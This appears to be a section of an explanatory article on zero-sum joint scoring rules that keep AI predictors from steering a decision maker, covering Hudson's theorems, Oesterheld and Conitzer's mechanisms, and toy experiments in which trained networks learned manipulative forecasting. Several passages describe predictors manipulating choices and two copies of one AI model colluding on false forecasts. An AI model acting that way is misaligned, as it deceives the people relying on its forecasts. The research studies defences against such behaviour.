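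Finally, no predictor can make her best action look worse than it is. If one did, another could report the truth about that action. She would then take it, because no other action would look better, and the honest predictor would again expect a positive payment. She therefore takes her best action, and each predictor is scored on its forecast of that action by a strictly proper rule.

The proof uses only her ranking of distributions. It never averages two distributions or assumes that she values a mixture in any particular way, so the theorem requires only that her preferences be complete and transitive. It therefore covers all three cautious valuations, as well as the optimist with the square-root risk function and the disappointed decision maker, neither of whom can pay a single predictor to recommend the right action every time. The payment doesn't depend on her valuation, so she can read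 the forecasts before settling on a valuation. Hudson also proves that among payments that treat all outcomes alike, only those of this zero-sum form can work for every such ranking, apart from an added amount that doesn't depend on the predictor's own report.

The predictors have no strict incentive to be honest about projects the decision maker turns down, but competition limits how far they can lie. Suppose the risk-weighted decision maker takes the steady project, and the predictors describe the bold one as paying either 100 or nothing. She would switch to the bold project if either forecast gave it more than a 70.7 per cent chance of success. If A reports less than about 49 per cent, B can make her switch by reporting just over 70.7 per cent, and B's report will still be closer than A's to the true 60 per cent. In equilibrium, both forecasts must therefore be between about 49 and 71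 per cent.

If the decision maker wants honest forecasts of other actions too, she can choose at random among those she finds acceptable. With a single predictor, she would have to give even disastrous actions some chance of being chosen. Alternatively, she can always take an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. This makes honesty about every action strictly optimal, but a slight error in one forecast could lead her to take a terrible action.

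The agent can repeatedly divide the possible actions into two halves, ask what would happen if she continued the search within each half, and keep the better one, instead of comparing every action with every other. With 1,000 possible actions, this takes ten comparisons. If another predictor predicts which action she will end up choosing, she needs only one comparison, between that action and the rest.

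### When the predictors' beliefs differ

The theorem assumes that the predictors have the same beliefs, a condition Hudson and colleagues still included when they stated the result in December 2026. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a LessWrong account of the research, explains what goes wrong without it. Suppose B knows nothing and gives the outcomes 0, 50 and 100 equal probabilities for both projects. B's Brier score is then 1/3 whatever happens, so A receives its own score minus 1/3. An honest A expects to receive 0.19 from the bold project and 0.67 from the steady one.

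A therefore has an incentive to steer an expected-utility maximiser to the steady project. If A gives the bold project a 40 per cent chance of success, the maximiser believes B's forecast instead, which has a mean of 50. A then needs only to add a 1 per cent chance of 100 to its forecast for the steady project, which lowers its expected score by 0.0002. The maximiser takes the steady project and loses 10.

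Two copies of the same AI model would have the same beliefs, but each would have to treat the other's forecast as fixed. If each copy instead assumed that the other would make the same choice it did, the two could coordinate on a false forecast. According to the post, ensuring that a model reasons in the right way is an open problem. The copies would also share mistakes, so if the model is overconfident, competition gives both a reason to report the same overconfident forecast.

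*Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*, the project's page on the research-funding site Manifund, reports that the work did not extend the theorem to predictors with private information. Hudson writes there that he doubts this can be done without unrealistic assumptions. One difficulty is that a predictor's payment depends only on its forecast for the action the decision-maker takes. It should therefore forecast what will happen given that she has chosen that action, and her choice reveals something about what the other predictors know. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* conjectures that predictors who repeatedly publish forecasts would converge on the beliefs they would have if they pooled their evidence. The obstacle to a proof is that a predictor might lie in an early round to mislead its competitors later.

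Believing the most favourable forecast is also unwise if the predictors make independent errors. Suppose each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the bold project's 60 per cent chance of success by 15 percentage points. At least one forecast will be 75 per cent in three cases out of four, and the risk-weighted decision maker will then value the project at 56 and take it by mistake. If she averages the forecasts, she will make this mistake in only one case out of four.

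### Averaging the forecasts

Hudson notes that a decision maker may be unwilling to discard half of the information when two forecasts conflict. Under Theorem 3, she can average them, but only if there are two predictors and her preferences satisfy the independence axiom, which ensures that if one predictor makes its forecast of an action more attractive, the average becomes more attractive too.

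Each predictor can then correct the other. Suppose A falsely reports that the bold project has a 40 per cent chance of success. If B honestly reports 60 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the projects. If B reports 62 per cent, the maximiser takes the bold project. B's exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.0008, while A's lie lowers A's by 0.08, so B has the higher expected score.

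With more predictors, one may not have enough influence to correct the rest. Suppose all four predictors forecast that the bold project will certainly fail. One predictor can at most switch to forecasting certain success for the bold project and a payoff of zero for the steady one. The average forecast is then 25 for the bold project and 37.5 for the steady one, so the decision maker still takes the steady project. No predictor can gain by changing only its own forecast, so the false forecasts are an equilibrium.

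If three of the four work together, they can each report a 70 per cent chance of success. The average rises to 52.5 per cent, she takes the bold project, and each of the three expects to gain 0.23 at the fourth's expense. Theorem 4 in Hudson's 2024 preprint therefore restores the result for any number of predictors, provided groups can coordinate in this way. The published version includes it only as a remark. Both theorems still require independence.

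Honest reporting is still an equilibrium when a shape-dependent decision maker averages the predictors' forecasts. If every other predictor is honest, a predictor can't outscore them by lying, and identical forecasts have the same average whatever the decision maker's valuation. She has a problem when honest predictors disagree. Suppose she has the risk-weighted valuation with the squared risk function, and two predictors forecast the outcome of a new action.

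| Forecast | Chance of 0 | Chance of 50 | Chance of 100 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First predictor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Second predictor | 0.293 | 0 | 0.707 | 50 |
| Average | 0.146 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 42.7 |

Under either forecast, she should take the new action over a certain 45. But under the average of the two forecasts, she values the action at only 50 × 0.854² + 50 × 0.354² = 42.7, so she takes the 45.

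This can't happen to an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose that both predictors' forecasts, p and q, favour action a over action b. If she gives the first forecast the weight w and the second 1 − w, then

EU(wpₐ + (1 − w)qₐ) = wEU(pₐ) + (1 − w)EU(qₐ) > wEU(p_b) + (1 − w)EU(q_b) = EU(wp_b + (1 − w)q_b).

The equalities follow from linearity. The inequality holds because each term on the left is larger than the corresponding term on the right, or equal to it if its weight is zero. The same argument works for any number of predictors.

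The risk-weighted decision maker could reply that the average describes her situation correctly. If she thinks each predictor is equally likely to be right, she does face a 15 per cent chance of getting nothing. But if she learned which predictor is right, she would take the new action in either case, although she rejects it now. The same conflict between her present and later preferences made her refuse the free survey.

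The optimist, who likes mixtures, has the opposite problem. If one predictor forecasts that an action will yield a certain 50 and the other forecasts a 25 per cent chance of 100, she would choose the action over a certain 55, although she values each forecast at only 50.

Agreement between predictors isn't always a good reason to follow them, however, because averaging their probabilities undercounts separate evidence. Suppose two predictors each give the bold project a 30 per cent chance of success, and then independent evidence raises each estimate to 45 per cent. An expected-utility maximiser using either estimate would still choose the steady project. But the combined evidence supports a probability of 61 per cent, which is high enough to favour the bold one. The unanimity result is an advantage of expected utility when the average is a sensible summary of what the predictors know.

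A shape-dependent decision maker can avoid averaging by picking one predictor at random and following its forecasts. Hudson proves, without assuming independence, that this also leads to the best action in every equilibrium. The drawback is that the decision maker has to ignore the other predictor's forecast when the two disagree.

### Experiments with trained predictors

Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A separate, randomly initialised network determined the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker had a random utility function and was more likely to take actions whose forecasts gave her higher expected utility. The training procedure was designed to let each network learn how its forecasts would affect her choice, so that it had every opportunity to become manipulative.

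The first experiment compared ordinary training with two kinds of zero-sum training. In one, the network competed with an exact copy of itself. In the other, the same network produced two slightly different forecasts through *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network.

Ordinary training gave the most accurate forecasts for the actions she took, because the network learned to steer her towards predictable ones. But the network's average accuracy across all eight actions rose early and then fell sharply, and her utility stopped improving. Under both kinds of zero-sum training, accuracy and utility kept rising. Hudson presents these results as training curves and gives no final scores in the text. The 2025 version adds error bars, which show that the differences from ordinary training are statistically significant.

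In the second experiment, the networks had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Competition with an exact copy reduced the manipulation about as well as training that ignored the effect of forecasts on her choice. The dropout version worked faster and left her with significantly higher utility than training that ignored this effect, but its advantage over the exact copy was not significant.

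Averaging the forecasts, having more than two predictors compete, or replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score changed the results little. According to Manifund, private information also made no difference in the toy model. This is weak evidence about predictors with different expertise, since dropout creates only small differences between forecasts. The simulated decision maker also judged actions by expected utility, so the experiments don't test whether the theorem covers valuations that depend on the shape of the outcome distribution.

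### Paying predictors who know different things

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that each predictor has a private piece of evidence, and that all the predictors agree on how likely each combination of evidence is and what it would imply. Their decision maker maximises expected utility.

In one mechanism, each predictor reports its evidence and the best action given every combination of evidence the others might have. It also reports how likely each combination is and what utility to expect. The decision maker looks up each predictor's recommendation for the evidence the others reported, follows the majority, and pays each predictor according to a decision scoring rule, for example by giving it a share of her utility. Honest reporting is always an equilibrium, even though no predictor has all the evidence.

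They also prove that paying predictors in shares is hard to avoid. If one predictor's evidence could still support any forecast for any action after the others have reported honestly, its payment must be a proper decision scoring rule, with the same limits as for a single predictor.

So no predictor may profit from the project's failure, just as a single predictor may not sell shares it doesn't own. Joint scoring does allow such profits. If A gives the bold project a 60 per cent chance of success and B gives it 70, A earns 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26 when it fails. This does not contradict the theorem, because Hudson's predictors all know the truth. In equilibrium they make identical forecasts for the chosen project, so neither gains or loses from its failure.

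Second, the decision maker cannot in general reward a predictor for changing her beliefs. In an ordinary prediction market, someone who correctly moves a probability from 50 to 10 per cent raises the expected Brier score from 0.50 to 0.82 and earns the difference, while someone who agrees with the market earns nothing. Suppose the decision maker plans to take the bold project, which she expects to yield 60. One piece of evidence would show that the bold project is certain to fail but that the steady one will now yield 60. Another would leave her beliefs unchanged. The predictor must expect the same payment for reporting either, because the decision maker's expected utility is 60 in both cases.

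Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying each predictor according to how much its evidence is worth before anyone knows what the evidence is. If she would give up 2.5 to learn what the engineer thinks of the plans, she can set the engineer's share in proportion to 2.5. A predictor whose evidence is worthless to her would get nothing, but it would then have no strict incentive to be honest.

### What each method requires

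| | Joint scoring, most favourable forecast | Joint scoring, average forecast | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences | Complete and transitive | Must also satisfy independence | Expected utility |
| Predictors' beliefs | The same | The same | May differ |
| What she has to judge | Forecast distributions | Forecast distributions | The outcome that occurs |
| What she can strictly elicit about the chosen action | Its whole distribution | Its whole distribution | Its mean |

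Joint scoring suits a decision maker who has two copies of one AI model and can read their forecasts but can't put a number on every outcome. To use it with a shape-dependent valuation, she must be willing to believe the more favourable forecast, or a randomly chosen one, when the two conflict. Shares suit a company with two engineers who have studied different parts of the plans, as long as it can measure its profit and wants to maximise its average profit.

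A cautious decision maker needs another scheme when her predictors have different information. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a special case in which one predictor may know the best action and another knows every action's distribution. If the first makes a recommendation, she follows it, pays the first in proportion to her utility, and pays the second a Brier score for its forecast. The second can't steer her because its forecast doesn't affect her choice.

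She could use the same division of labour with a convex valuation by paying the first predictor according to her recommendation rule. This works even if the predictors disagree, and she gets an honest forecast of the whole distribution for the action she takes. But she acts only on what the first predictor knows, so if the second has evidence that the action is a mistake, she is still committed to taking it.
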